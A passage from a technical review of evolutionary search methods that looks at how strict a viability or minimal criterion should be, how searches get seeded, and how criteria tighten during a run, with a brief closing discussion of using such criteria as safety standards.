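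The experiment is even less informative about how loose a criterion can be. Soros and colleagues describe a sweet spot between order and chaos, and say that coherent change is readily visible only in the middle of the range. But they do not report that any run with a forgiving criterion stagnated. Those runs covered all the colours, showed the most varied behaviour and got better at planting. Variety alone would favour the forgiving setting, so preferring the moderate one means valuing orderly change too.

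Every run also began with the same two-coloured seed. The strict runs that stayed near magenta and blue may have done so partly because of that seed, and one with more colours might have given the search more ways to move. In 2014, Soros and Stanley used two seeds, one for a magenta and blue border and one for a cyan and blue border, and both led to diversification. But they tested them only at the moderate threshold, where the later experiment also found plenty of movement.

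Both measures count body colours, which is a more serious problem because the criterion is itself a rule about body colours. Tightening it is almost bound to reduce the variety of colours, at least for a while. Populations under a strict criterion could have kept evolving new ways to move without scoring any higher. The spread of paths that Soros and Stanley measured in 2014 would have been a more independent check. The researchers' observations of behaviour suggest more variety under looser criteria, but they are descriptions of videos, without measurements.

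Finally, the strict runs may have been slow rather than stuck. The criterion limits how far a creature's colours can differ from the ground, but each success adds new ground for later creatures to differ from. Suppose creatures had to get from all-magenta ground to an all-green body, with each one planted on the body before it. The total difference is 2, and the strict criterion allows less than 0.4 at a time, so this would take at least six successful plantings, compared with at least three under the moderate criterion. The colour rule itself doesn't make green unreachable, and creatures might need fewer plantings on ground where several colours meet.

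Soros and colleagues accept that a longer run may compensate for an overly strict criterion. But they also say the strict runs reached "an effective equilibrium", in which case more time would achieve little. Longer runs could show whether the search was slow or stuck, since the number of bins filled would keep rising if it were only slow, instead of leveling off. At the original speed, a run ten times as long would take about two months.

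### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the sweep or tried the thresholds in between. Soros's dissertation tested the hypothesised conditions for open-ended evolution, but again in Chromaria. More recent work has gone in other directions. In *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), for example, the program adjusts the constraints automatically, rather than the experimenter varying their strictness.

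*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) is the closest later test, though it compares kinds of criterion instead of degrees of strictness. Kachler and Miras simulated 30 robots, some predators and some prey, and repeated each experiment ten times. A predator reproduced when it caught a prey. A prey reproduced when a predator died nearby and no other prey was closer. The program filled a third of vacancies with random controllers and the rest with mutated copies of successful ones, so if inheritance gave no advantage, about 66% of successful predators should have had inherited controllers.

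The figure for predators was 72.5%. Predators approached their nearest visible prey at an average of 1.95 cm per second, while prey moved away from predators at 0.67 cm per second. Of the prey caught, 65% had inherited controllers, so inheritance hadn't made prey better at escaping. Kachler and Miras suggest that predators improved because they had to meet an explicit behavioural criterion and prey did not.

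That may be right, but the two species also had different tasks and different ways of dying. The prey's rule rewarded staying close to predators, which works against learning to flee. The improvement was in a single task, hunting, and could happen without a continuing supply of new behaviour. The result supports making a criterion depend on what a candidate does, but it doesn't show how strict that criterion should be.

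### Selection pressure in a model of technology

Soros and colleagues liken strictness to selection pressure in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, since both tend to make a population converge. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated human technology and found that stronger selection on a society's technology went with longer survival and greater complexity, which seems at first to conflict with that view.

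Their model represents a society by two strings of binary digits. One stands for its technology and the other for its needs, problems and goals. Effectiveness, $E$, measures how well the strings match. It equals one minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If $C_T$ is the length of the technology string and $C_S$ the length of the needs string, the society's resources in each generation are

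$$R = C_S E - C_T(1-E)$$

Longer strings count as more complex. They can bring in more resources, but they also lose more when they match badly. For example, technology 1011 and needs 1111 differ by one edit over a length of four, so $E$ is 0.75 and $R$ is 2. When both strings have the same length, a society makes a surplus only if $E$ is above one half.

Resources determine how many changes the society can consider in a generation. Each proposed change deletes, flips or inserts one digit in the technology or the needs. The society always adopts a change that improves the match. It adopts any other change to its technology with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the selection pressure on technology. A similar parameter, $\lambda$, governs changes to its needs. A society that has used up its resources and an initial reserve of 100 can make no more changes. Winters and Charbonneau call this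 an absorbing barrier because a run that reaches it can't recover.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of the two pressures, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98% of all runs ended at the absorbing barrier, including every run with both pressures at 0.01. Runs were most likely to reach the full 10,000 generations when the pressures were 0.95 for technology and 0.80 for needs, but only 11.4% of those runs did. Strong selection on technology with weak selection on needs worked better than the reverse. They attribute this largely to their resource formula, under which adopting technology that is both longer and less effective takes a lot of resources.

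When selection was very strong, with both pressures at 0.99, societies lasted longest on average, about 3,060 generations, but many remained stuck with very simple technology. The average string was only about 11 digits long. A few runs escaped and their strings kept growing, one to almost 3,000 digits. Winters and Charbonneau conclude that open-ended growth needs strong selection to keep technology effective and enough random change to keep the society from stagnating.

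None of this measures how strict a viability criterion can be. Under a viability criterion, a candidate that meets a fixed standard can reproduce even if it is worse than its parent. The technology model instead compares each change with the society's present state, and $\eta$ sets how often the society rejects a change that isn't an improvement. If a change made the match slightly worse but still good enough to produce a surplus, it would always pass a criterion that required only a surplus, but at $\eta = 0.99$ the society would accept it only one time in a hundred.

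The model's closest equivalent to a viability criterion is the requirement that a society have resources left, which the main simulations never vary. The 98% figure therefore describes how often societies failed one fixed condition, averaged over many settings, including some with hardly any selection. It also depends on each run having only one society, so a single failure ends the run. In Chromaria, by contrast, the queue of parents remains no matter how many offspring fail.

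In the technology model, runs under the strongest selection survived but developed little, much like the strict runs in Chromaria, though for a different reason. Once technology matches needs exactly, no change can improve the match, so at a selection pressure of 0.99 the society rejects 99% of the changes it considers. Requiring every candidate to improve on its parent could trap a search in the same way, even if the viability criterion is easy to meet.

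## Experiments on supplying a first viable individual

All 50 runs in the Chromaria sweep began with a creature that could already plant itself. Under a strict criterion, waiting for a random candidate to pass may take longer than the whole run, so a designer can instead write the first viable one by hand, find it with an easier search, or let failing candidates breed until one passes. The choice affects how far the search can later diverge.

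### Novelty search with a pass mark

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, introduced minimal criteria novelty search by adding one rule to ordinary novelty search. The program first runs each candidate, for example by steering a simulated robot through a maze, and checks its behaviour against the criterion. It then gives candidate $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

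where $\rho$ is the usual sparseness measure of novelty. High scorers breed, so the candidates with the most offspring are those that pass in an unusual way. Failing candidates breed only if nobody passes. In that case every score is zero and the program has no reason to prefer one parent over another, so the search is effectively random until the first success.

Lehman and Stanley compared this method with plain novelty search and fitness-based search in two maze experiments. In one, a robot passed if it ended inside the maze, and the search needed no seed. In the other, a robot passed only if it reached the first goal point, and the search needed a seed. Lehman and Stanley evolved that seed beforehand with plain novelty search and gave it to all three methods.

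In both experiments, minimal criteria novelty search found solutions more consistently than either of the other methods. A criterion can therefore help a search by excluding regions that don't lead to a solution. If a robot could reach an area a hundred times the size of the maze, a novelty search that spread out evenly would leave only about one robot in a hundred inside. Rejecting the others concentrates the search inside the maze. But the experiments measured whether a run solved its maze, not whether it kept finding new behaviours afterwards. In the second experiment, all three methods also received the same seed, so the results show the effect of the criterion but not of the seed.

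Lehman and Stanley warn that a stringent criterion may leave the search in its random phase, so they recommend a seed. They also warn that a seed helps little if nearly all its altered copies fail, as with the Avida self-replicator that had no self-replicating neighbours.

### Seeds written by hand

Thomas Ray started Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, with an ancestor he had written himself, and Avida also started with a hand-written ancestor. A hand-written seed is sure to meet the viability criterion, but its author has usually designed it to do a job well, which may not make it easy to vary.

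In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze compared Avida's standard hand-written ancestor, which has 15 instructions, with 58 self-replicators of the same length that they had found at random. They started ten populations from each and rewarded programs that could perform any of nine logical operations, such as NOT. After 10,000 generations, each of the random self-replicators had evolved at least one new operation in at least one population. The hand-written ancestor had done so in only one of its ten populations, and it evolved the fewest new operations of all 59 starting programs.

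The researchers also tested whether 170 random self-replicators, including these 58, could evolve to copy themselves faster. Most of them more than doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. The researchers call the roughly 3% that didn't double it evolutionarily sterile, although a lineage could evolve without doubling its fitness. Seeds that can hardly change therefore seem uncommon in Avida. However, the sample included only programs whose offspring could also reproduce, which made this result more likely.

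How a seed works internally can affect what evolves from it. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, fixed the length of programs at 15 instructions and found 75 replicators in a billion random programs. All but one used one of two copying methods. The larger group, with 62 replicators, was better at evolving faster copying, while the other 12 were better at evolving new operations. Seven of the 12 evolved new operations in all ten populations, whereas 36 of the 62 never did. Both groups meet the same viability criterion, so a designer can't use it alone to identify which seed has more room to diverge.

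### Seeds from an easier search

If nobody knows how to write a candidate that meets the viability criterion, an easier search may find one. Lehman and Stanley ran a preliminary novelty search with no criterion, and it produced a robot that could meet the stricter one. The designer must then decide whether to start the main search from the first success or improve it first.

Improving the first viable individual can make the later search less successful. LaBar and colleagues evolved their replicators for 1,000 generations with selection for copying speed alone, then used the fittest descendants as seeds in a new search for logical operations. Before this treatment, 26 of the 62 replicators in the larger group had evolved an operation in at least one population, but afterwards only seven did. The treatment made little difference to the smaller group.

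They think this happened because the larger group kept acquiring mutations that sped up copying. These mutations took up instructions that could otherwise have changed freely and eventually produced an operation. The smaller group acquired fewer of them, so more of its instructions remained free to vary. The fixed program length probably made this worse, since a program that can grow has more space for new functions. In the earlier experiment, where programs could change length, all 58 random self-replicators evolved at least one operation. But that experiment also used larger populations, so length may not explain the whole difference.

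A preliminary search can also be part of the main run. In *Fitness and Novelty in Evolutionary Art*, Vinhas, Assunção and colleagues evolved images and counted an image as viable if it reached a minimum quality score, based for example on whether a classifier detected a flower. Their program selects for quality alone until more than 15 of its 100 images pass, then selects for both quality and novelty. If fewer than two pass, it returns to quality alone. This produced a larger set of acceptable images than selecting for quality alone throughout. The method puts more pressure on the population than a pure viability criterion would, because quality still affects selection after an image has passed.

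### Letting failures breed

Passing a viability criterion normally allows a candidate both to breed and to count as a result. A program can separate the two by letting failing candidates breed while reporting only those that pass. This removes the need to supply a viable seed and may let the search cross gaps between viable designs. For example, if binary strings must contain an even number of ones to pass, a search that flips one digit at a time can't get past its seed, because every flip produces a string that fails. If failing strings can breed too, a second flip produces a string that passes, and the search can eventually reach every viable string.

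Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, use two populations. One contains candidates that satisfy all the constraints and is selected for performance. The other contains candidates that break at least one constraint and is selected for the smallest violations, regardless of performance. Parents breed only within their own population, but the program tests every offspring and puts it in the population it belongs to, so parents that break constraints can still produce a viable individual.

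The usual alternative to separate populations is to subtract a penalty from the score of any candidate that breaks a constraint. Too high a penalty effectively eliminates every such candidate, but if it is too low, the search fills up with high-scoring candidates that break constraints. Kimbrough and colleagues see no principled way to choose the penalty, and separate populations remove the need for it.

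Their method can start with no passing candidates at all. In one case, it ran for more than 2,500 generations before finding one that passed. They also traced the origin of the genetic material in their best solutions, and found that the failing population influenced this material and sometimes contributed most of it. They expect the method to help most when the best solutions are near the boundary between passing and failing, where the descendants of failing candidates tend to appear. These were optimisation problems with a stated goal, so the results don't show that breeding from failing candidates keeps an open-ended search going.

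Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, adapted the method to search for variety. They evolved strategy-game maps made of passable tiles, impassable tiles, player bases and resources. A map passes if paths connect every base to every other base and every resource. Among random maps, about 3% of small ones passed, compared with 852 in a million medium ones and 10 in a million large ones.

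In both of their versions, the program selects passing maps for novelty. In feasible-infeasible novelty search, it selects failing maps for being close to passing, which it measures by

$$f = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{RB}$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of bases and resources, $u_b$ is the number of blocked paths between bases, and $u_r$ is the number between bases and resources. For example, a map with two bases and four resources scores $2/8 = 0.25$ if one resource is cut off from both bases and everything else is connected. In the dual version, the program selects failing maps for novelty too, so it doesn't need a measure of distance.

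The researchers ran each method 50 times, with 100 maps and 100 generations per run. In one set of runs, offspring combined parts of two parents (crossover), with a 1% chance of mutation. In the other, they were mutated copies of one parent. On large maps, the methods differed greatly in how soon they found a first success:

| Method | What failing maps are selected for | Runs with a success, crossover | Average generation of first success, mutation |
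|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criteria | nothing | 7 of 50 | 20.4 |
| Plain novelty search | novelty | 34 of 50 | 16.9 |
| Feasible-infeasible, dual | novelty | 30 of 50 | 17.1 |
| Feasible-infeasible | closeness to passing | 50 of 50 | 6.2 |

With mutation, every method found a passing map in every run. Generating 10,000 large maps independently would give about a 10% chance of finding one that passes, close to the 14% for minimal criteria search with crossover. But with mutation, minimal criteria search needed only about 2,000 maps on average, whereas independent sampling would need about 100,000. A search that treats all failures alike can therefore be much faster than random sampling if its mutations tend to produce viable designs.

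A search can find a passing map and later lose it. Plain novelty search doesn't favor passing maps, and on large maps its final populations contained almost none. Liapis and colleagues prevent this loss in the two-population methods by having passing maps produce at least half of all offspring, however few passing maps there are. When they removed this rule from the dual version on large maps with crossover, the average number of passing maps at the end fell from 44 to 1.2.

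In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues applied the feasible-infeasible approach to MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the behaviour space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. They used the combination to generate levels for games in which players dodge many projectiles.

Letting failed candidates reproduce violates Soros and Stanley's first condition, that candidates must first pass the criterion. This is harmless when a failure is only an unplayable map. But if the criterion is meant to exclude dangerous programs, the search would have to create and examine those programs. The version that worked best also requires a measure of how close a failed candidate is to passing, which a verdict of "not shown to be safe" doesn't provide.

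### What a seed costs in diversity

Liapis and colleagues repeated their experiments with two kinds of seeding. In one, they added a single hand-drawn map that passed to an otherwise random population. In the other, they started with a whole population of random passing maps, all without impassable tiles. They measured diversity as the average share of tiles that differ between two passing maps in the final population. For large maps, the results were:

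| Method | No seed | One seed | All seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criteria, crossover | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.315 |
| Feasible-infeasible, crossover | 0.361 | 0.360 | 0.343 |
| Feasible-infeasible dual, crossover | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.391 |
| Minimal criteria, mutation | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Feasible-infeasible, mutation | 0.544 | 0.472 | 0.498 |
| Feasible-infeasible dual, mutation | 0.523 | 0.467 | 0.496 |

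A seed increased diversity when the search would otherwise have spent most of the run without a passing map, as happened with minimal criteria search and the dual method when they used crossover. With mutation, every method soon found a passing map without a seed, and the hand-drawn seed reduced diversity by 9% to 13%. On small and medium maps, the same kind of seed reduced diversity by less than 3% with mutation, since those searches could find other passing maps more easily.

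The type of seed explains part of the loss. The hand-drawn map was crowded, and Liapis and colleagues suggest that mutations could easily block its paths. Starting from one map doesn't in itself set the seeded runs apart, because an unseeded minimal criteria run also descends from its first success, or from a few that appear together. Minimal criteria search breeds only from maps that pass, so the share of passing maps in its final population roughly equals the offspring pass rate. With mutation, that share was 32% without a seed, 27% with the hand-drawn map and 72% with open maps as seeds. All three rates are thousands of times higher than the random pass rate of 0.001%.

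The open maps were much more robust, but they didn't lead to the most varied populations. None of them had impassable tiles, so the experiment can't show what a range of very different seeds would have done. It also measures variety by comparing tiles in the final population, which leaves out what a run explored earlier and favours mutation, since mutation changes tiles directly.

The results with one seed and crossover give the best evidence for letting failures breed, because every method had a passing map from the start. In that setting, the dual method ended with 57% more diversity than minimal criteria search, although it had only about half as many passing maps. With mutation, it did slightly worse than minimal criteria search. Breeding from failures therefore helped when crossover kept offspring close to their parents, but not when mutation already made large changes.

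More recent systems use large language models to write the altered copies of a program, and often the model can write the first working candidates too. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes searches for mobile-network programs that start either from scratch or from five fixed programs, with 64 proposals per run in both cases. All the evolutionary versions kept improving with more proposals. LLM-based systems usually rank candidates by a target score, so their results are only indirect evidence about viability criteria, but some compare different seeds.

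*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) includes such a comparison on a task that involves rearranging table data so that a language model can reuse cached work. The search divided its population into separate groups called islands. When all the islands started from the best existing program, the score never rose above 0.74, possibly because they all stayed in the same region of the search space. Only runs with diverse seeds did better, and one of these reached 0.7755. Starting from a very simple program also made the search stagnate.

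Seeds that behave identically can lead to different results. *RankEvolve* (2026) wrote the same formula for ranking search results in three ways, each with more structural freedom than the last, and evolved each version separately. A pass-or-fail test of behaviour could not have distinguished the three seeds at the start. The more restrictive seeds kept the search near the original formula, while the freer ones led to less obvious improvements, though no version was best on every measure.

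*LEVI* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model for a series of seeds, each deliberately different from the earlier ones. The system keeps distinctive weak seeds because they may lead to regions of the search space that small changes to a stronger program would not reach. A strict viability criterion would discard any of these seeds that failed it. A designer using such a criterion could first find several distinct seeds that pass, or let the weak ones breed without counting them as results.

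Using several seeds also divides the budget, so each lineage gets less time to develop. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied a similar choice between launching more runs and giving each run more iterations. The best division depended on the task, the search method and the total budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty. So the result of comparing one seed with several at one budget may not hold at another.

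Reusing other people's programs is an easy way to get varied seeds, but *TurboEvolve* (2026) warns that such programs may contain backdoors, which evolution could spread and refine. If a population descends from one seed, a fault that the viability criterion misses can pass to every candidate.

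## Experiments with criteria that tighten or adapt during the run

A designer who has no seed can start with a criterion that every candidate passes and tighten it as the population improves. If one random candidate in a million meets the final criterion, random search needs about a million tries to find one. The designer could instead reach that criterion in 20 steps, where half of the candidates that pass one step also pass the next. Twenty halvings still leave about one random candidate in a million, but the search only has to find the better half at each step. With 200 candidates per step, it might need about 4,000 in total.

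That saving depends on whether the survivors' altered copies can spread through the region that still passes, and whether that region contains a path to the next step. If the candidates that do best at the tenth step have all reached a dead end, the next ten steps will keep them there. Experiments with rising thresholds have produced both outcomes. Other experiments have no schedule, and the test changes because the problems evolve together with the candidates that solve them.

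### A threshold that follows the population

*Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search* (Gomes, 2012) describes progressive minimal criteria novelty search. It keeps the scoring rule of the original minimal criteria method, but its criterion is a minimum fitness that the program raises during the run.

The threshold $c$ begins at the lowest possible fitness, usually zero. In each generation $g$, the program finds $v_g$, the fitness below which $P$ percent of the current population falls, and sets

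$$c_g = c_{g-1} + S\,\max(0,\ v_g - c_{g-1})$$

where $S$, a number between 0 and 1, controls the speed. With $P$ at 50, $v_g$ is the median fitness. If the threshold is 0.20, the median is 0.40 and $S$ is 0.25, the threshold moves to 0.25. If the median then drops to 0.10, the threshold stays at 0.25, because the rule never lowers it. If the median had stayed at 0.40, the threshold would have closed a quarter of the remaining gap in each generation, leaving about 6% of it after ten.

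Once a candidate passes the criterion, its fitness no longer matters, so one that barely passes can outrank the fittest. Candidates that fail can still enter the archive of past behaviours, which makes similar behaviours look less novel later.

Gomes tested the method on simulated swarms whose robots all have the same neural network. In an aggregation task, robots with short-range sensors start at random places in a large arena and have to gather into one cluster. In an energy task, five robots gradually lose energy and have to take turns at a single charging station. In one version of the energy task, the robots lose energy at a constant rate, and in the other they lose more when they drive faster.

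In the version with speed-dependent losses, selecting for fitness alone favours robots that hardly move, because they last slightly longer and score slightly better. These robots rarely find the charger. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, report that 10 of 30 fitness-based runs on this task never reached a fitness much above that of random controllers.

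Pure novelty search has a different problem, which depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. A short description recorded the number of surviving robots and their average energy. A longer one also recorded how much the robots moved and how far they stayed from the charger. With the longer description, pure novelty search kept finding new combinations of movement and distance, but in nearly all of them at most one robot survived.

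Using the short description, Gomes found that the rising threshold beat both fitness-based evolution and pure novelty search in both versions of the energy task. The best swarms from pure novelty search kept three of the five robots alive, while the best under the rising threshold kept four or five. But in the later article, Gomes and colleagues found that the threshold beat pure novelty search only with the longer description, and that the two methods did about equally well with the short one. The threshold therefore seems to help most when the behaviour space contains a lot of useless novelty.

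In the aggregation task, fitness is a good guide and all the methods did fairly well. The rising threshold ended ahead of pure novelty search, but its lead over fitness-based evolution was statistically significant only for the first 150 of 250 generations.

A rising threshold might also reduce variety, so both studies mapped which behaviours each method had explored. For the longer descriptions they used Kohonen maps, which arrange typical behaviours on a grid with similar ones close together. In the energy task, the search with a rising threshold covered as wide a range as pure novelty search and explored swarms with several survivors more heavily. With the longer description, Gomes found that it covered an even broader range. Keeping several robots alive takes coordination, so pure novelty search had mostly varied behaviour in easier ways, and the threshold made the search explore the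 number of survivors too. In the aggregation task, the threshold did exclude some behaviours that pure novelty search had reached, all with very low fitness.

These maps combine candidates from the whole run, including the early generations, when almost everything passed. If a search covered most of the space while the threshold was low and then stalled, its map would still look full. To detect the stall, the researchers would have had to count the new behaviours that appeared after the threshold rose.

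### How strict the threshold can be

Gomes also varied the strictness of the criterion in the version of the energy task where speed costs energy. He compared fixed thresholds, without a seed, with rising thresholds that used different values of $P$:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed at a fitness of 0.03 | The search started, but did slightly worse than pure novelty search |
| Fixed at 0.07, 0.10 or 0.20 | The search never got started and was in effect random |
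| Rising, $P$ = 25 | Slightly wider range of behaviours than at $P$ = 50 |
| Rising, $P$ = 50 | More exploration of successful behaviours than at $P$ = 25 |
| Rising, $P$ = 75 | Very narrow range, stuck partly among poor solutions |

When the fixed threshold was too high, the best fitness in a run averaged 0.065, so even a threshold of 0.07 was slightly too high. A search whose threshold began at zero could easily do the same task. A fixed criterion can therefore stop an unseeded search at a level it could have passed later. Starting from a seed might also have solved this problem, but Gomes did not test that.

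The threshold can also be too strict. At $P$ = 75, when only about the top quarter of the population could score, the search explored high-fitness behaviours less than it did at $P$ = 50, even though the threshold was meant to push it towards them. Runs that raised the threshold quickly, with $S$ at 0.75, also did significantly worse than runs that raised it more slowly.

In the aggregation task, $P$ = 75 did as well as $P$ = 50, and $P$ = 25 did worse. Gomes explains the difference by how reliable the fitness function is. A search can safely discard most of its population if high fitness leads towards good solutions, but a strict threshold speeds up the move into a dead end when high fitness leads there instead. No single percentile is safe for every task, and a designer usually won't know beforehand whether a new task's fitness function is reliable.

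### When progress requires a detour

Three years later, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared several ways of combining novelty with fitness. A simulated robot had to navigate one of six mazes, and each method had 30 runs per maze. The researchers recorded how often each method solved the maze and how evenly it explored it. They again used the population's median fitness as the rising threshold.

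This time the method was "generally ineffective". Its only significant advantage over pure novelty search was that a larger share of the robots it produced could solve the maze. It did better in two mazes where distance to the goal is a fairly good guide, and worse in two where that distance is highly misleading.

The scoring rule suggests why. A robot's fitness is 1,500 minus its final distance from the goal. Suppose a dead end lies 100 units from the goal, and the only route to the goal passes through a corridor 200 units from it. Robots that stop in the dead end score 1,400, and robots that stop in the corridor score 1,300. As the population fills the dead end, the threshold climbs past 1,300, and because it never falls, robots that stop in the corridor can never again earn a novelty score. The search can then solve the maze only if a single mutation turns a robot that stops in the dead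 end into one that gets through the corridor to a point closer to the goal.

Two other methods solved the mazes most often. One treated novelty and fitness as separate objectives, and the other added the two scores with equal weight. A low fitness score doesn't cancel a robot's novelty in either method, so an unusual robot in the corridor still has a chance to breed. The method with separate objectives also explored the mazes almost as evenly as pure novelty search.

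The swarm and maze results are compatible. A threshold on progress removes both useless candidates and stepping stones, and its net effect depends on which it removes more of. A requirement to stay inside the maze would have left the corridor open, because it doesn't depend on how close a robot is to the goal. The effect of a criterion that excludes harm similarly depends on whether the routes to useful candidates run through harmful ones.

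### Boundaries that close in on a target

Dario Floreano's laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne developed viability evolution, a method that uses no ranking (Maesani, Fernando and Floreano, 2014, *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*). The designer specifies a target range for each property that matters. For an electronic filter, the properties might be three measures of how it passes some frequencies and blocks others.

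The program begins with random candidates and sets every range wide enough to include all of them. It then repeats these steps:

1. It tightens all the ranges together until at least a chosen share of the population falls outside, and removes those candidates.
2. It makes mutated copies of the remaining candidates, choosing less often from large families so that no lineage takes over.
3. It removes any copy that falls outside the ranges.
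4. Once it has produced as many new viable candidates as it removed, it tightens the ranges again.

The run ends when the ranges reach their targets. The program waits for the population to recover before tightening the ranges again, so the offspring pass rate determines how quickly they tighten. If a tightening removes 50 candidates and half of all copies pass, the program needs about 100 copies before it can tighten again. At a pass rate of 1%, it needs about 5,000. Viable parents stay in the population between tightenings, so the lineage doesn't die out, but the ranges can stop tightening.

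The benchmarks were small enough for Maesani and colleagues to enumerate every possible candidate. In ten of the problems, a candidate consisted of two 12-digit binary numbers, which gives about 16.8 million possibilities. They set the target so that about 100 of these met it, matching the size of the starting population. The random pass rate was therefore about six in a million, and a random starting population had about a 0.06% chance of containing a candidate that met the target.

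Across 50 runs per problem, viability evolution kept more genetic diversity than a standard genetic algorithm that selected for fitness on all ten problems, and it finished with more distinct solutions on nine. When the target consisted of several separate regions, it found more of them. Its runs took longer, but it tested fewer candidates per region found on the two problems where the researchers measured efficiency.

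Gradual tightening explains only part of viability evolution's advantage. When the researchers gave the genetic algorithm the same rule against large families, viability evolution still found more solutions on four problems, but the two methods performed about equally on the rest.

Maesani, Iacca and Floreano (2015), in *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization*, built a faster version that combines many local searches, each with its own boundaries. A candidate $x$ satisfies a constraint when $g(x) \le 0$, so a positive $g(x)$ measures how badly it fails. Whenever a local search finds a successful new candidate $y$, it updates the boundary $b$ for that constraint:

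$$b \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \min\left(b,\ \frac{g(y)+b}{2}\right)\right)$$

If the boundary allows a violation of 8 and the new candidate's violation is 2, the boundary moves to 5. It stops at zero, where it matches the real constraint.

The researchers tested this version on 13 standard problems with between 2 and 20 variables. All 25 runs on every problem came within 0.0001 of the known optimum, and the median number of candidates tested ranged from 482 to 61,072. On 12 of the 13 problems, the method tested fewer candidates than the best of six rivals based on differential evolution, a common evolutionary algorithm. Some methods that use the slopes of the constraints were much faster than this one. In tests on four engineering problems, it found a better stepped-beam design than the best in the literature, but took almost 2.8 times as long as the fastest rival to design a spring.

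A search can therefore start with random candidates and end with a population that meets a criterion almost none of those candidates could have met. But these methods solve constrained problems and then stop. On the 2014 benchmarks, a search that continued at the target would have run out of new solutions after about 100. Maesani and colleagues suggested in 2014 that boundaries could represent a changing environment in an open-ended search and a designer could add or remove them at any time, but they did not test the idea.

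### Mazes that need solvers

A criterion can also become harder or easier to meet even if its wording stays the same. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolve a population of mazes alongside a population of robots. A maze may reproduce only if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot may reproduce only if it can solve at least one maze. The program needs no fitness function or measure of behavioural novelty.

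A robot that can handle an extra turn makes a slightly harder maze viable. That maze then gives later robots a new way to qualify. Soros and Stanley had this process in mind when they required new individuals to create new opportunities for meeting the criterion. Here the opportunities are mazes to solve rather than the patches of coloured ground in Chromaria.

Each maze needs a robot that can solve it and each robot needs a maze it can solve, so neither population can start without the other. Brant and Stanley therefore ran a separate search for viable individuals before the main run. Both the mazes and the robots' solutions then became more complex. The mazes had a fixed size in the first version, and a later version let them keep growing.

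Because a robot has to solve only one maze to meet the criterion, a single easy maze could qualify an entire population of robots that can solve no others. To prevent this, Brant and Stanley later limited how many robots could use the same maze to qualify. With 50 mazes and a limit of five robots per maze, at most 250 robots can qualify, and reaching that number requires using every maze. The limit preserved diversity without the need to compare genomes.

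Unlike a higher threshold, the limit doesn't make any maze harder to solve, but a robot can now fail because too many others have already solved the same maze. Near-copies of a successful robot will fail more and more often as its mazes fill up, while a robot that solves an unused maze can still pass. A stricter limit therefore penalises resemblance, whereas the strict colour test in Chromaria favoured offspring that resembled their parents. This means that making a criterion harder to meet doesn't always keep a search close to its seed.

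The rule doesn't require difficulty to keep rising, though. Robots could spread across many easy mazes that differ only trivially, and all of them would qualify.

### Bounds on difficulty

Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and makes the courses harder by adding features such as gaps and stumps. Each course has its own controller, which the program trains during the run.

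The program creates a new course by altering one whose controller already does well. It tests existing controllers on the altered course and admits the course only if the score lies between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is currently too hard to learn from, and a higher one means it is too easy. Among the courses that pass, the program gives priority to those least like earlier ones. It limits the number of active courses by retiring the oldest.

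The bounds are fixed, but the set of courses that fall between them changes as the controllers improve. A course with a wide gap might give a score of 20 early in the run, when no controller can jump well, and 120 later. The program would reject it the first time and admit it the second. Unlike the rising threshold in the swarm experiments, the lower bound therefore doesn't permanently exclude any course.

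POET also tries controllers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current controller when another does better. This can help when a controller is stuck, because its replacement may have learned a useful skill on another course.

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied this process in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, using a system modelled on POET that evolves video-game levels and the networks that play them. They traced the family trees of levels and players, and analysed how the criterion affected the diversity of levels and the transfer of players between lineages. Their main finding was that these transfers were rare but crucial to the system's success.

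That finding makes it harder to judge strictness by averages. A stricter criterion might reject a level that looks like a minor variant of others but would have trained the player that another lineage needed. Rejecting that level might barely change the diversity of levels, yet remove one of the search's few ways out of a dead end. Measuring the full harm from a stricter criterion would require tracing later successes back to the levels they depended on and checking which of those levels it would have excluded.

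### Whether a moving criterion can serve as a safety standard

In viability evolution, the ranges match the designer's targets exactly by the end of the run, and the program removes every candidate that falls outside them. The final population therefore meets a standard as strict as a fixed criterion would have set. This partly answers the objection that using these methods for safety would relax the standard because the threshold adapts.

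Tightening raises a different concern if candidates can do harm during the search, because the looser early limits permit more of it. Suppose a program admits 200 candidates in each generation and runs each one once. Its criterion first allows a 10% chance of harm per run, then cuts that limit by a quarter each generation. After about 40 generations the limit is one in a million. By then the criterion has permitted up to 80 harmful runs on average, 20 of them in the first generation. A fixed limit of one in a million would permit an average of 0.05 harmful runs over 250 generations.

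As with allowing failed candidates to reproduce, this matters little for filter circuits or simulated robots, but a great deal for programs that can act outside the test. Containment could reduce the danger, but safety would then depend on the containment rather than the criterion.

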